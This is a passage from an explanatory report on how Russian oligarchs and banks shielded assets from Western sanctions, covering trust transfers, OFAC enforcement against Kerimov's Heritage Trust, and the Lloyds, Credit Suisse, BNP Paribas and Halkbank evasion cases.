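There is no suggestion that Zhukova knew about the change. The administrators had the power to make it without telling her. She is an American citizen, is not under sanctions and has publicly condemned the war.

### Two jets and a warrant

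An American judge considered one of the rearranged trusts in June 2022, in a case about two private jets. The jets belonged to two shell companies, which belonged to a Jersey company, which a Cypriot firm held on behalf of a trust called Europa. In *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant in Rem*, an FBI agent named Fowler told the judge that Abramovich had made his children the beneficiaries of Europa and HF in about February 2022. Fowler argued that Abramovich nevertheless owned or controlled the jets. He relied largely on papers from the jets' purchases in 2017 and 2020, in which Abramovich's representatives had named him as the ultimate owner.

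The U.S. Department of Justice announced that the judge had found probable cause and authorised the seizure. The case was about export controls, so the judge did not need to ignore a transfer made to avoid sanctions. From early March 2022, an American-made jet that a Russian owned or controlled needed a licence to fly into Russia, and both jets had flown to Moscow without one. Abramovich's children are Russian citizens too, so the flights would have needed a licence even if the jets had really become theirs. Probable cause is also a low standard, and the judge relied only on the government's evidence.

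The government still did not get the jets, which it valued at $400 million. It believed one was in Russia and the other possibly in Dubai, according to The Moscow Times (2022). Some later press reports describe the jets as seized, but the warrant only gave permission to seize them.

An owner can also protect a yacht or aircraft, though not a house, by physically moving it while keeping it in his name. The smaller jet landed in Moscow for the last time on 15 March, the day the EU listed Abramovich. Kaca (2022), in *EU Sanctions against Russian Oligarchs and Entrepreneurs*, a briefing from a Polish foreign-policy institute, reports that Abramovich sent two superyachts to Turkey.

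### Owners who acted closer to the deadline

The Russian shareholders of ABH Holdings, a Luxembourg company that owns Alfa-Bank affiliates and other businesses in Europe, changed who owned the company without moving any of its assets. The EU listed Mikhail Fridman, who owned about 32 percent, and Petr Aven, who owned about 12 percent, on 28 February 2022. It listed German Khan and Alexei Kuzmichev on 15 March. That month Khan and Kuzmichev transferred their shares to Andrei Kosogov, a business partner who was not on the sanctions lists, raising his stake from 3.9 to about 41 percent. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, cites press estimates that the shares were worth more than $4 billion.

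If Khan and Kuzmichev had kept their shares, the four listed men would together have owned more than 80 percent of ABH, and banks that add up listed owners' stakes would have had to treat the company as frozen. After the transfer, the listed owners held about 44 percent.

The public accounts place the transfer in March but don't give the day, so it is unclear whether it happened before the EU's freeze began to cover Khan's and Kuzmichev's shares on 15 March.

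On 28 February, the day the EU listed Aven, a Cypriot firm called Abacus, which managed his trusts, began sending $5 million from an Austrian bank to an HSBC account in Britain. The account belonged to a company controlled by Stephen Gater, who managed Aven's estate in Surrey. The date alone doesn't show whether the transfer began before the listing.

Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), which was investigating Aven, said in court papers that the EU sanctions took effect at 5:49 p.m., after the transfer had started. An EU official told ICIJ that they took effect at 12:01 a.m., which would put the transfer after the freeze. Austria's central bank agreed with the 5:49 p.m. time, while an official at Austria's interior ministry agreed with 12:01 a.m. Abacus pointed out that two banks had completed the payment without blocking it, and said it could not have known in advance that the EU would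 list Aven.

Gater told HSBC that the trust was "just streamlining" the upkeep of the estate by paying every six months instead of every month. HSBC found the payment unusual and reported it to the NCA as a likely attempt to get round sanctions. It froze three accounts linked to Aven on 23 and 25 March, eight and ten days after Britain listed him. A court later froze nine accounts, and six of them, holding about $1.3 million, were still frozen in late 2023. Aven and Gater denied wrongdoing, and neither had been charged by then.

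The $5 million payment on the last day was also only about 0.1% of Aven's wealth, which Forbes put at $4.2 billion. It looks less like an attempt to save his fortune than money for household expenses. He probably expected his accounts to stop working.

Mordashov, the largest shareholder in the German travel group TUI, transferred most of his €1.4 billion stake to Ondero, a Caribbean company controlled by the mother of his children, according to Kaca. He also left TUI's board. German authorities opened an investigation. Melnichenko left the boards of EuroChem, a fertiliser producer, and SUEK, a coal company, and withdrew his holdings. Kaca gives no value for Melnichenko's holdings and no date for either man's transfer. The date matters in Mordashov's case because a transfer on 27 February would have been lawful in the EU, but by 1 March it would have been a dealing in frozen shares.

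Usmanov, a mining and telecoms businessman, says he had nothing left to move. His spokesman said that most of his British properties and his yacht had gone into irrevocable trusts "long ago", according to The Independent's *Oligarch ‘had already sold mansions’ before hit by UK sanctions*. A person who puts property into an irrevocable trust can't take it back. The spokesman also said that Usmanov had given up his rights as a beneficiary to his family and could use the houses only by renting them. The prime minister's spokesman would not say whether this was true but was confident that the sanctions would have a significant impact.

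Usmanov also owned 49 percent of his main company, USM, just below the threshold. In October 2025 his spokesman repeated that independent trustees owned the yacht and that Usmanov had not been a beneficiary for a long time. If the spokesman is right, the freeze missed these assets because of decisions made well before 2022. It missed the gold that Russia's central bank stored in Russia for the same reason.

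### What an early transfer proves

A transfer just before a listing looks suspicious, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the owner was avoiding sanctions or that he succeeded.

Sanctions are a more likely explanation for Abramovich's 2022 deeds than the division of family property, though nobody has published a letter in which he or his advisers say so. The deeds covered ten trusts in one month, days after a public threat of sanctions, and a family has little reason to care whether a share is 50 or 49 percent. A lawyer could still present them as the next step in dividing the family's property. Abramovich was in his mid-fifties and had adult children, who were already due to inherit his share of the art trust when he died, and his ex-wife had received her half more than a year before the invasion.

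Even if he put the property in the trust to avoid sanctions, the transfer may have been lawful, provided that he really gave the property away. It belongs to his children if they can sell it and spend the proceeds without asking him, but a government can argue that he kept control if the trustees still consult him.

The amount that escapes a freeze also depends on what the owner gets in return. If an owner sells a $1 billion stake at full price the day before he is listed, and the money goes into his Luxembourg account, the freeze misses the shares but applies to the $1 billion in cash. If he gives the stake to his wife instead, there is no cash to freeze. The reports on Khan, Kuzmichev and Mordashov describe transfers worth billions but omit what, if anything, the recipients paid.

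An arrangement that seems to have worked can fail years later, as Kerimov's Delaware trust did. The table at the start of this section mostly reflects what was known in 2022 and 2023, so some of its entries may be out of date.

### Why leaked cases cannot give a rate

These cases don't show what share of listed owners moved assets in advance. Kaca counted 45 prominent Russians, including officials, businessmen and family members, whom the EU listed between 23 February and 15 March 2022. The transfers in this section involve seven of them (16 percent), but nobody checked the other 38 in the same way.

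Most of what is known about Abramovich comes from one firm's leaked files. Those files became part of Cyprus Confidential, a leak of 3.6 million documents from six Cypriot firms and a Latvian company. An owner who used a lawyer in Dubai instead would not appear in it, however much he moved. Journalists also search such files for famous names and suspicious dates, so they have little reason to write about an owner who moved nothing in February 2022.

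Suppose there are 100 listed owners, and reporters have the files of ten and find that four of them changed their trusts in February. If the ten were typical, about 40 of the 100 did so. But people who hire a Cypriot trust company are probably better than average at planning around the law, so the true number could be well below 40. It could also be higher, if the most careful owners left Cyprus years ago, and reporters couldn't tell which from the four cases alone.

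A count of banks' suspicious activity reports partly measures how closely the banks were looking, and they tend to look hardest at a customer once he is in the news. HSBC and the online bank Monzo filed ten such reports about Aven around 23 March 2022, more than a week after Britain had listed him. Banks may also never report a transfer that looks like ordinary estate planning.

To calculate what share of their assets owners moved before they were listed, a researcher would need to know what every listed person owned in, say, November 2021 and on the day of listing, and compare the change with that of similar people who were never listed. Nobody has such data for businessmen, but it exists for Russian banks after 2014.

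### Which Russian banks moved first after 2014

Russian banks that expected to be blocked started selling foreign assets as soon as the United States sanctioned the first bank, and some did so more than a year before their own listing. Mamonov, Pestova and Ongena show this in *Crime and Punishment*, using the monthly balance sheets that banks filed with Russia's central bank.

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, Western governments sanctioned 44 Russian banks in 12 rounds over five years, starting with Bank Rossiya that same month. Twenty of the 44 were state-owned banks and their affiliates, including Sberbank and VTB, which held half of the banking system's assets. The sanctions barred them only from raising new long-term money in the West. The other 24, which were much smaller, faced a full block. Many were owned by businessmen close to the Kremlin or operated in Crimea.

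A state-owned bank could therefore guess in March 2014 that its turn might come. The study compares 36 of these banks with private banks of similar profile that had no known state ties and never came under sanctions. The two groups' foreign business had moved in step for the previous two years. Over the next two years it diverged:

| Type of bank | Foreign assets, as a share of all assets | Foreign borrowing, as a share of all liabilities |
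|---|---|---|
| Later barred from raising new money | Down 2.3 points | Up 2.1 points |
| Later fully blocked | Down 2.4 points | Down 2.4 points |

The blocked banks held about 12 percent of their assets abroad at the start of 2014, so a fall of 2.4 points is about a fifth of that. The gap peaked two years later at 5.5 points, or nearly half. These comparisons are rough, because the 12 percent describes the group as a whole and the estimates are averages across banks. Even so, the typical bank seems to have kept most of its foreign assets abroad.

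Some banks moved much faster. RNCB, which operated in Crimea, cut its foreign assets from 17 to 2 percent of its total assets within two months of the action against Bank Rossiya. The United States did not list RNCB until December 2015, when little was left to freeze.

The big state banks, by contrast, expected to lose access to Western lenders, so they borrowed while they still could. The four largest sold $7.3 billion of bonds abroad between the end of February and July 2014, more than twice as much as in the previous five months. They paid the same average interest rate as before, 4.4 percent, so Western investors do not seem to have demanded extra interest for the risk of sanctions.

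The two-year figures include time after many of the banks had been sanctioned. Gazprombank was sanctioned in July 2014 and Sberbank that September, so for them most of the two years came after their own sanctions and cannot count as anticipation. The study separates the periods before and after sanctions. The big banks stopped selling foreign assets once they were sanctioned, and the blocked banks rebuilt some of theirs, by up to 2.3 points. Most of the selling therefore came in advance, and the smaller banks may have sold more than they needed to.

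The balance sheets do not show which countries the assets were in. A bank that moved $100 million from Frankfurt to Hong Kong would have put the money out of the West's reach without changing its total foreign assets, so the study could miss some of the most effective transfers. The study would also count a bank that sold assets in Kazakhstan as preparing for Western sanctions, though the bank may have had other reasons.

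The banks seem to have been reacting to public news. There is no sign that they started selling before March 2014, as they should have if the Kremlin had tipped them off before it annexed Crimea. Mamonov and colleagues also expected banks with head offices near the Kremlin to be better informed and so to sell more, but they found no such pattern for foreign assets. If anything, the smaller banks farther from Moscow sold more, though the evidence is weak.

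About 40 private banks with political connections never came under sanctions in those years but may have feared them. When the study adds the ones that seemed most likely to be targeted, the average reaction shrinks by about 46 percent but does not disappear. Fear of sanctions therefore probably spread beyond the state banks, though it affected private banks less.

Mamonov and colleagues conclude that imposing the sanctions in stages gave banks time to prepare, and that sanctioning them all at once would have harmed Russia more. This is plausible for the small blocked banks, because RNCB could not have sold its foreign assets over two months if it had been listed on the same day as Bank Rossiya. Researchers cannot use the same data to run a similar test for 2022, when the warnings were much longer and the targets far larger, because Russia's central bank stopped publishing the balance sheets.

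## How did companies and trusts shield assets after listing?

Companies and trusts protected listed people's assets mainly by keeping the owner's name off the account. A bank that searches its customers for Suleiman Kerimov will not find him if the account belongs to a company owned by a trust that benefits his relatives. OFAC blocked Heritage Trust, which it says held his American assets, 1,539 days after listing him. The trust still held about $1.3 billion when it was blocked.

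### The chain behind one investment

In 2016 GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, was raising money to invest in an American company. According to OFAC (2025), GVA's managers visited Kerimov at his estate in France at least twice, showed him the company's prototypes, and persuaded him to invest. His nephew Nariman Gadzhiev then finalized the amount at $20 million. The money reached a US bank on 13 September 2016, about 19 months before OFAC listed Kerimov on 6 April 2018.

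By the time of the listing, there were four entities between Kerimov and the investment.

| Entity | Based in | Who was behind it, on paper |
|---|---|---|
| GVA Auto, which held the investment | Delaware | Prosperity Investments |
| Prosperity Investments | Guernsey | Definition Services |
| Definition Services | British Virgin Islands | Heritage Trust |
| Heritage Trust, formed in July 2017 | Delaware | Kuncha Kerimova, who created it for her descendants |

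Even a bank that traced the ownership chain to the top might have concluded that Kerimov had no stake. Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Wrongly Accused US Trust of Aiding Sanctioned Russian Oligarch, Lawsuit Says* (2025) describes a lawsuit in which Kerimova says the trust agreement barred Kerimov by name from receiving any assets. OFAC's evidence against him came from people's behavior, which screening software could not have found in a customer's file. GVA had met Kerimov in person, and for years afterwards it consulted Gadzhiev, who passed on the wishes of "the Investor".

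### Where the four years went

OFAC seems to have known nothing about the shares for the first three years, about 70 percent of the total delay. In April 2021 it learned that someone was about to transfer shares in a US company, allegedly for the benefit of a blocked person. It did not say who told it. The company had recently gone public, and GVA planned to hand out the shares in June, when a temporary ban on selling them ended. OFAC traced the shares to Heritage Trust and blocked the trust on 23 June 2022, some 14 months after learning of the transfer. It announced the block a week later, as Axios' *U.S. blocks $1B in Delaware trust tied to Russian oligarch* (2022) reported.

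GVA did not fully comply when OFAC demanded its records in June 2021. It handed over about 173 documents and certified in October that it had finished. Two years later, after OFAC told the firm that it faced a penalty, GVA produced about 1,300 more.

Heritage Trust's assets might have escaped if OFAC had taken a few more months to block them. In 2022 OFAC issued a licence that let US trusts wind down certain business with Russians. According to Kerimova's lawsuit, the people running Heritage Trust decided to use the licence to move the assets to a foundation in Liechtenstein. OFAC says its block stopped the "imminent liquidation and flight" of everything the trust owned.

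GVA Auto, which OFAC says was Kerimov's investment, grew in value from $18.5 million in December 2018 to as much as $436 million in April 2021. But he doesn't seem to have got any of this money out. GVA tried to sell the stake in 2019, but one of the trust's American fiduciaries (people who manage a trust's property for others) turned the sale down. Another attempt failed in 2020, and a dispute over who was owed what held up the 2021 payout. OFAC has not published a similar history of the trust's other assets, so it is unclear how much of that money left before 2022.

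### The people who knew

In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA $215,988,868, the legal maximum. Almost all of it was for dealing with Kerimov's property, and about $2 million was for handing over documents late. The total is nearly 12 times the $18.5 million that GVA had planned to pass on to Definition. The fine came seven years after the listing, too late to speed up this freeze, but it may persuade other fund managers to report such assets sooner.

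In May 2018, GVA's lawyers concluded that Prosperity was not blocked, because no listed person owned half of it on paper. OFAC says they were wrong. The lawyers also warned GVA that Kerimov could not be involved in any sale, even indirectly, but GVA then sent the terms of a sale to his nephew.

Even careful legal advice can fail if it depends on what the client discloses. In December 2025 OFAC (2025) settled with an American lawyer and former government official who had served as fiduciary of a Russian oligarch's family trust. OFAC did not name either man or the trust. After the oligarch's listing, the fiduciary hired sanctions specialists, who found that the trust did not appear to be blocked. They had wrongly understood that one of the oligarch's relatives played no real part in running it. OFAC accepted $1,092,000 to settle 122 apparent violations. It considered the case non-egregious,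 but said the fiduciary had worked with the oligarch for so long that he should have recognized the error.

Some owners put their assets in other people's names after being listed. The US listed Arkady Rotenberg, a Russian businessman, in March 2014. He then sold his son Igor 79 percent of a drilling company, Gazprom Burenie, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Designates Russian Oligarchs, Officials, and Entities*. Rotenberg's brother Boris, also listed, owned another 16 percent. The sale cut the listed owners' share from 95 to 16 percent, well below the level at which OFAC's ownership rule applies. OFAC did not list Igor and the company until April 2018.

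OFAC acted faster against Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest men, whom the United States listed in December 2022. He had transferred a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, one for each of his minor children. OFAC says it decided that he still had an interest in the foundations and stopped their money from passing through US banks before it listed them in June 2024.

Finding a property does not always prevent its sale either. According to OFAC (2025), an American working through an Atlanta property company mortgaged, renovated and sold a blocked person's house in 2023 and 2024. OFAC had ordered him to stop, and the buyer knew nothing about it.

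### Should governments sanction the wealth managers instead?

Since so much depends on a few insiders, governments could target them directly. Chang, Harrington and colleagues (2023) argue in *Complex Systems of Secrecy* that this may be more effective and efficient than sanctioning the insiders' clients one at a time.

The study used the database that ICIJ built from the Panama, Paradise and Pandora Papers, three large leaks of offshore records. The database links clients to their companies and trusts, and those entities to the firms that set them up. The study's map leaves out the entities and connects clients directly to the firms. If Ivanov owns a company in the British Virgin Islands that a Cypriot law firm created, the map has a line from Ivanov to the law firm. The Russian map contains 6,311 clients and 510 firms, or about 12 clients per firm.

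Chang and colleagues then deleted the firm with the most clients from each country's map, then the second and third, and measured how well the rest stayed connected. The Russian and Chinese maps collapsed after one or two deletions, while the American and Hong Kong maps changed much less.

The network of clients can break apart without anyone losing access to money. One of the study's measures counts the pairs of clients still connected through shared firms. Suppose 100 clients are all connected, forming 4,950 pairs. If deleting one firm splits them into ten groups of ten, only 450 pairs remain, and the measure falls by 91 percent. Yet all 100 clients may still have an adviser. An oligarch selling a villa needs someone to handle the sale, and his connection to other oligarchs hardly matters.

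When a firm is deleted, clients who used only that firm disappear from the study's map. The study does not model them looking for another firm, as real clients would. Chang and colleagues argue that wealth managers are hard to replace because their work is complex and Russian clients trust very few people, which is plausible but untested. Heritage Trust dealt with GVA through one American fiduciary in 2019 and a different one in 2020, so at least that role was not tied to one person. Gadzhiev would have been much harder to replace because he knew both his uncle and the investments.

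The leaks probably also make clients look more dependent on one firm than they are. The study's average of 1.04 advisers per client leaves out any adviser whose files did not leak. The researchers looked for 41 sanctioned oligarchs and found 26, partly by approximate name matching. Their map counts connections rather than dollars, so a dormant shell company can count as much as a billion-dollar trust.

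Chang and colleagues report that firms with more sanctioned clients tended to have fewer clients overall, which would make those firms convenient targets for sanctions. Their figures for 14 firms barely support this. The five firms with one sanctioned client had a median of 666 clients, while the four with two had a median of about 3,060. The best example of the reported pattern is Markom Management, a London firm connected to six of the 26 oligarchs. It had 369 clients in the database, so sanctioning it would also have disrupted the affairs of 363 others, many of whom were probably not on any sanctions list.

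The study's main historical precedent is weak too. It says a ban on services to Iranian officials helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, but the passage it quotes is about Iran's inability to access its foreign reserves.

OFAC has since taken a similar approach to Kerimov. In November 2022 it listed Gadzhiev, the Swiss financier Alexander-Walter Studhalter and eight of Studhalter's companies, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Global Russian Military Supply Chain* (2022). There seems to be no public evidence of how much money this cut off, or whether Kerimov found new managers.

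### When the authorities may be wrong

OFAC also listed Kerimov's wife, two adult daughters and adult son that day because they were related to him. Listing relatives is quicker than proving who controls which assets, since a bank can search for relatives by name. It also freezes anything they earned themselves. In March 2023 the EU's General Court annulled the listing of Violetta Prigozhina, the mother of the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, because the EU had shown little more than that she was his mother.

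Kerimova says OFAC is wrong about Heritage Trust. She says the money is family wealth meant for descendants who are not under sanctions, and that Kerimov had no position in or influence over the trust. The clause barring him is consistent with this, but a good lawyer would also have written it if the trust were a front. GVA's dealings with Gadzhiev strongly support OFAC's view of that one investment. Some of the evidence comes from a 2023 court filing by GVA, which was disputing the proceeds with the trust's company and so had its own reasons to describe the money as Kerimov's.

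Her complaint about procedure is stronger. OFAC blocked the trust without adding it to the SDN List, and its published procedure for getting off the list does not cover how to challenge such a block. A family with a genuine claim could wait years for an answer.

A company called GTS waited years for a payment that a US bank blocked in 2022 because of a possible link to Alfa-Bank. OFAC took until April 2026 to refuse a licence to release it. Seiden Law, which represented GTS, argued that the payment had reached GTS's bank on 31 March 2022, six days before the United States blocked Alfa-Bank. GTS got its money after it sued. This account comes from the winning side, but the dates make the argument look strong.

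American courts rarely overturn listings. In September 2026, a federal appeals court sided with OFAC against two German traders who had bought gold and other metals from Russian sellers. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Endorses Broad Reach of US Sanctions* (2026) cites the case as a sign of how hard such challenges remain. But in May 2026, a judge stopped the Treasury from enforcing sanctions on Francesca Albanese, a UN human-rights expert, after her family sued. He based his decision on free speech, according to Reason's *Judge Stops U.S. Treasury From Sanctioning Someone's Speech* (2026), so it does little to help someone who says OFAC has confused his property with a relative's.

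### What an ownership register could add

Many governments have required companies to report who really owns or controls them, to make hidden ownership easier to find. But in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened company ownership registers to everyone, because it intruded too far on owners' privacy. Authorities and banks kept their access, and journalists could still request it if they showed a legitimate interest. The United States had only just started collecting ownership reports when the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country in March 2025, so that only certain foreign companies still had to report.

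Because of the American exemption, a bank would again have to ask GVA Auto, a Delaware company, who was behind it. With a complete register, an investigator could have traced GVA Auto through Guernsey and the British Virgin Islands to Heritage Trust in an afternoon. The register would probably have listed Kerimova and her descendants at the top of the chain, because the trust's papers named them. The investigator might have noticed the surname and asked questions in 2018, three years before OFAC did, but would still have needed GVA's messages to show that Kerimov was giving the instructions.

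## How long did banks evade earlier US sanctions?

Lloyds, Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas each spent more than ten years hiding sanctioned customers' names from the New York banks that would have had to stop the payments. About 14 years passed between the first known violations and the settlements, and by the lowest counts the three banks moved $9.7 billion in that time. They knew whose money they were moving, unlike a bank that misses a hidden owner such as Suleiman Kerimov.

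### How the names disappeared

Suppose a company in Khartoum in 2005 wants to pay a supplier in Singapore $1 million, and the company's bank keeps its dollars at a bank in Geneva. The payment must pass through a bank in New York, whose software searches the payment message for listed names and for words such as "Sudan". If the Geneva bank writes only that it is paying on behalf of a customer, the software finds nothing and the money goes through. Updating the list faster or making the matching more sensitive would not help, because the message doesn't include the customer's name.

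Lloyds staff removed customers' names and addresses from payment messages and called this "repairing" or "stripping", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lloyds TSB Bank Plc Agrees to Forfeit $350 Million* (2009). Credit Suisse promised its Iranian customers that an employee would check every message by hand before it left the bank. It also sent the customer's details directly to the recipient's bank, while the New York bank received a separate message that showed only a transfer between two banks. Credit Suisse used this ordinary payment method for about 60 percent of payments unrelated to sanctions and about 95 percent of payments involving Iran, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Factual Statement* (2009), which the bank accepted as part of its settlement.

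Some of the hidden payments were legal. Until November 2008, an exemption let US banks handle some dollar payments involving Iran if they passed between two non-Iranian foreign banks. But Credit Suisse's staff believed that the Bank of New York would refuse any Iranian payment, even a legal one, so they tried to hide the Iranian origin of them all.

| Bank | Years of conduct | Value processed | Penalty | First violation to settlement |
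|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyds | 1995 to January 2007 | Over $350 million | $350 million, January 2009 | About 14 years |
| Credit Suisse | 1995 to 2006 | At least $536 million | $536 million, December 2009 | Almost 15 years |
| BNP Paribas | 2000 to 2012 | At least $8.83 billion | $8.97 billion, June 2014 | About 14 years |

The starting date of the evasion depends on the source. Soon after the United States imposed sanctions on Libya in January 1986, Credit Suisse had a written policy of leaving out Libyan banks' names, which would make the delay almost 24 years. Lloyds admitted to the Manhattan district attorney only that it had falsified New York banks' records from 2001 to 2004, according to Iran Watch's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement with Britain's Lloyds Bank for Violations of Sanctions* (2009).

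The value of Credit Suisse's payments is also uncertain. In its agreement with prosecutors, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Credit Suisse DPA*, the bank acknowledged at least $536 million in transactions. Cuba Solidarity Campaign's *Credit Suisse to pay $536M for blockade violations* (2009) cites a court document that puts the illegal transactions at more than $1.6 billion, about three times as much.

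HSBC, Standard Chartered, Commerzbank and UniCredit also reached large settlements. Commerzbank paid $1.45 billion in 2015 over claims that it had moved money for sanctioned parties, including Iranian ones. HSBC's $1.9 billion payment is a weaker indicator of sanctions evasion because it also settled money-laundering claims. International Business Times UK's *BNP Paribas Pays $9bn and Pleads Guilty to Violating US Sanctions* mentions only the money-laundering claims.

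Prosecutors based the penalties in the table on the sums processed, so the two are close. But a penalty does not bring the escaped money back. In the Khartoum example, the supplier in Singapore keeps its $1 million, and years later the Geneva bank pays the US authorities $1 million of its own.

The sums processed don't measure the targets' wealth either. A company with $10 million that spends it all and earns it back every month sends $120 million through New York in a year.

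### What BNP Paribas knew

BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, handled about nine-tenths of the money in the table. Shortly after the United States imposed sanctions on Sudan in 1997, BNP's Geneva subsidiary became the only European correspondent of a Sudanese state bank. By 2006, the subsidiary was managing letters of credit (a bank's promises to pay an exporter once the goods ship) for about a quarter of Sudan's exports and a fifth of its imports. The state bank's deposits there made up about half of Sudan's foreign-currency assets. BNP admitted this in its plea agreement, which is included in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. BNP Paribas S.A* (2014).

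BNP left Sudanese names out of payment messages, often because the customers asked it to. It also moved money to accounts that other foreign banks held in Geneva, and those banks then sent the dollars through New York under their own names. BNP staff called these banks "satellite banks", and BNP admitted that the arrangement had no business purpose except evasion.

In 2004, regulators found weaknesses in how BNP's New York branch monitored payments from abroad. BNP promised that September to improve the branch's controls. Shortly afterwards, executives from Paris and Geneva met and decided to stop using the branch for payments involving sanctioned countries and send them through an unrelated American bank, which knew even less about the payments.

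A law firm gave this plan some support in a memo the following month. It told BNP that US sanctions applied to every dollar payment cleared in the United States, and that the American bank clearing the payments would have to block the forbidden ones. But it suggested that BNP might escape a penalty if none of its own American offices took part. This was wrong, though not absurd at the time. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Enforcement Action Highlights Potential OFAC Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2009), the Lloyds case in 2009 appears to have been the first in which Washington penalised a foreign bank for causing an unrelated American bank to break sanctions.

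BNP staff objected well before that. In August 2005, a senior compliance officer in Geneva wrote that nine Arab banks had accounts there only to clear dollars for Sudanese banks, and that this got round the US embargo. The next month, compliance officers raised their concerns at a meeting of senior executives. An executive from Paris dismissed the concerns and asked that nobody take minutes.

Between March and June 2006, two law firms warned BNP that it could be liable even if it used another American bank. In July, BNP issued a group-wide policy accepting that US sanctions applied to dollar payments by foreign banks. Compliance staff still approved continuing the Sudanese business at a credit committee meeting that month, because the relationship was old and the commercial stakes were significant. BNP moved another $6.4 billion for Sudanese clients over the following year.

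The bank stopped in June 2007, after OFAC officials raised the matter with its New York executives in May and then asked for an internal investigation. Years of internal warnings had not made it stop.

The Cuban business was smaller but lasted longer. BNP took part in eight dollar lending arrangements for Cuban companies and their trading partners. In February 2006, American banks blocked three payments because back-office staff had mentioned Cuban names by mistake. BNP removed the names and resent the money as a single sum, through a bank that had already blocked part of it. When a law firm advised BNP to consider leaving such arrangements, a senior lawyer in Paris told the firm to stop work on the file. The last Cuban dollar payments came in early 2010.

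Most of the Iranian payments were for a Dubai company owned by an Iranian energy group. American investigators approached BNP in early 2010, and it agreed to cooperate. In December 2011 a British bank blocked one of the Dubai company's payments and told BNP why. BNP kept processing the company's payments until November 2012.

| Payments | Period counted | Amount | Why the count starts then |
|---|---|---|---|
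| Sudan | July 2006 to June 2007 | $6.4 billion | BNP's own policy now accepted that US law applied |
| Cuba | October 2004 to early 2010 | $1.747 billion | The law firm's memo had circulated in Paris |
| Iran, the Dubai company | December 2011 to November 2012 | $586.1 million | The British bank had warned BNP |
| Iran, an oil company | 2009 | $100.5 million | The exemption for Iranian payments had ended |

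These four amounts add up to $8.8336 billion, the sum BNP agreed to forfeit. The total therefore appears to leave out money BNP moved before it clearly knew this was wrong, including more than four years of Sudanese payments. International Business Times reported that investigators counted what they could prove "dollar for dollar". It also reported that, before the plea, the Wall Street Journal had put the hidden transactions officials had identified at nearly $30 billion.

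At least $4.3 billion of the $8.8 billion involved parties on OFAC's SDN List. If New York banks had seen those names, they would generally have had to freeze the money, not just send it back.

In the summer of 2014, BNP became the first global bank to plead guilty to large-scale, systematic sanctions violations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*. The $8.9736 billion penalty combined the forfeiture with a $140 million fine. BNP's payments to other American authorities, including OFAC's $963 million, counted towards this total. BNP also had to part with 13 employees, including its group chief operating officer, and some of its business lines could not clear dollars through New York for a year.

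The fine was set at twice BNP's gain, so the gain was about $70 million. In total, the bank paid about 128 times that amount.

Several employees said they had not believed US law applied to a bank in Paris or Geneva. Some said they had left out Cuban names only to avoid delaying payments that might turn out to be lawful. These explanations are more convincing for 2003 than for 2007. Prosecutors credited BNP with a large review of its transactions, but the bank produced no meaningful records from Geneva until May 2013, and even those were heavily redacted because of Swiss secrecy law. The delay made it harder to charge the people responsible. One executive who had arranged Iranian business was a US citizen, and BNP waited to disclose his case until eight months after it was too late to prosecute him.

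### Halkbank and the Iranian oil money

The alleged evasion at Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, was more than twice as large as BNP's proven total, but Halkbank paid nothing and no court ruled on whether it was guilty.

American prosecutors charged Halkbank in 2019 with fraud, money laundering and conspiracy. They said it had secretly moved $20 billion of restricted Iranian money, according to The Straits Times' *Turkey's Halkbank, U.S. Justice Department agree to resolve criminal charges, judge says*. The alleged scheme used front companies in Iran, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates to turn Iran's oil revenue into gold and cash. Prosecutors also said the bank had justified transfers of oil money with documents for food shipments that never took place. The transactions took place from 2012 to 2016, according to Zougla's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report.

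BNP hid a name from banks in New York, whereas prosecutors say Halkbank hid the purpose of the payment. If a bank says that $5 million of Iranian money is paying for wheat, another bank can check every name in the transaction and still not know whether the wheat exists unless someone looks for the ship carrying it.

For scale, $20 billion is a little over a fifth of the $89.6 billion that an official at Iran's central bank said sanctions had blocked abroad in 2015. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a total of transfers over several years and the second is a balance.

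Reza Zarrab, a Turkish-Iranian gold trader, pleaded guilty in 2017 to bank fraud, money laundering and conspiracy. Zougla reports that he then testified against Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a Halkbank executive, and also implicated President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Turkish ministers. Zarrab was still awaiting his own sentence, so he had a strong reason to please prosecutors. Atilla was convicted of bank fraud and conspiracy in 2018 and returned to Turkey in 2019 after serving most of a 32-month sentence. He denies wrongdoing.

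Halkbank pleaded not guilty and argued that, as a state-owned company, it was immune from prosecution in another country's courts. That argument took five years to settle:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Judge Richard Berman, Manhattan | No immunity |
| 2021 | Federal appeals court | No immunity, because the 1976 law on foreign states does not protect commercial activity |
| 2023 | Supreme Court | The 1976 law does not cover criminal cases; the appeals court must consider older common law |
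| October 2024 | Federal appeals court | No immunity under common law |
| October 2025 | Supreme Court | Lets that decision stand |

Halkbank lost the argument but never faced trial. It reached a deal with the Justice Department in March 2026, and Judge Berman dismissed the case on 17 June, according to Cyprus Mail's *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey’s Halkbank* (2026). The bank admitted no crime but agreed to avoid transactions that benefit Iran and to let a monitor review its controls. Turkish officials had earlier offered to settle for about $100 million, two people told Reuters.

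Erdoğan had called the prosecution "unlawful" and "ugly", and he said in October 2025 that President Trump had told him the problem was finished. The Justice Department said dropping the case would help curb support for Iran, and prosecutors also cited Turkey's role in ceasefire talks between Israel and Hamas. Halkbank described the case as "definitively and finally closed", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US court dismisses case against Türkiye's Halkbank*.

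### What German banks did when sanctions arrived

Court cases cover only banks that investigators caught. *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2018) covers all of Germany's banks, using their confidential monthly reports to the country's central bank. The reports show how much each bank held in loans, securities and other assets in every foreign country from 2002 to 2015. They list foreign branches and subsidiaries separately, so the study could compare them with their head offices in Germany.

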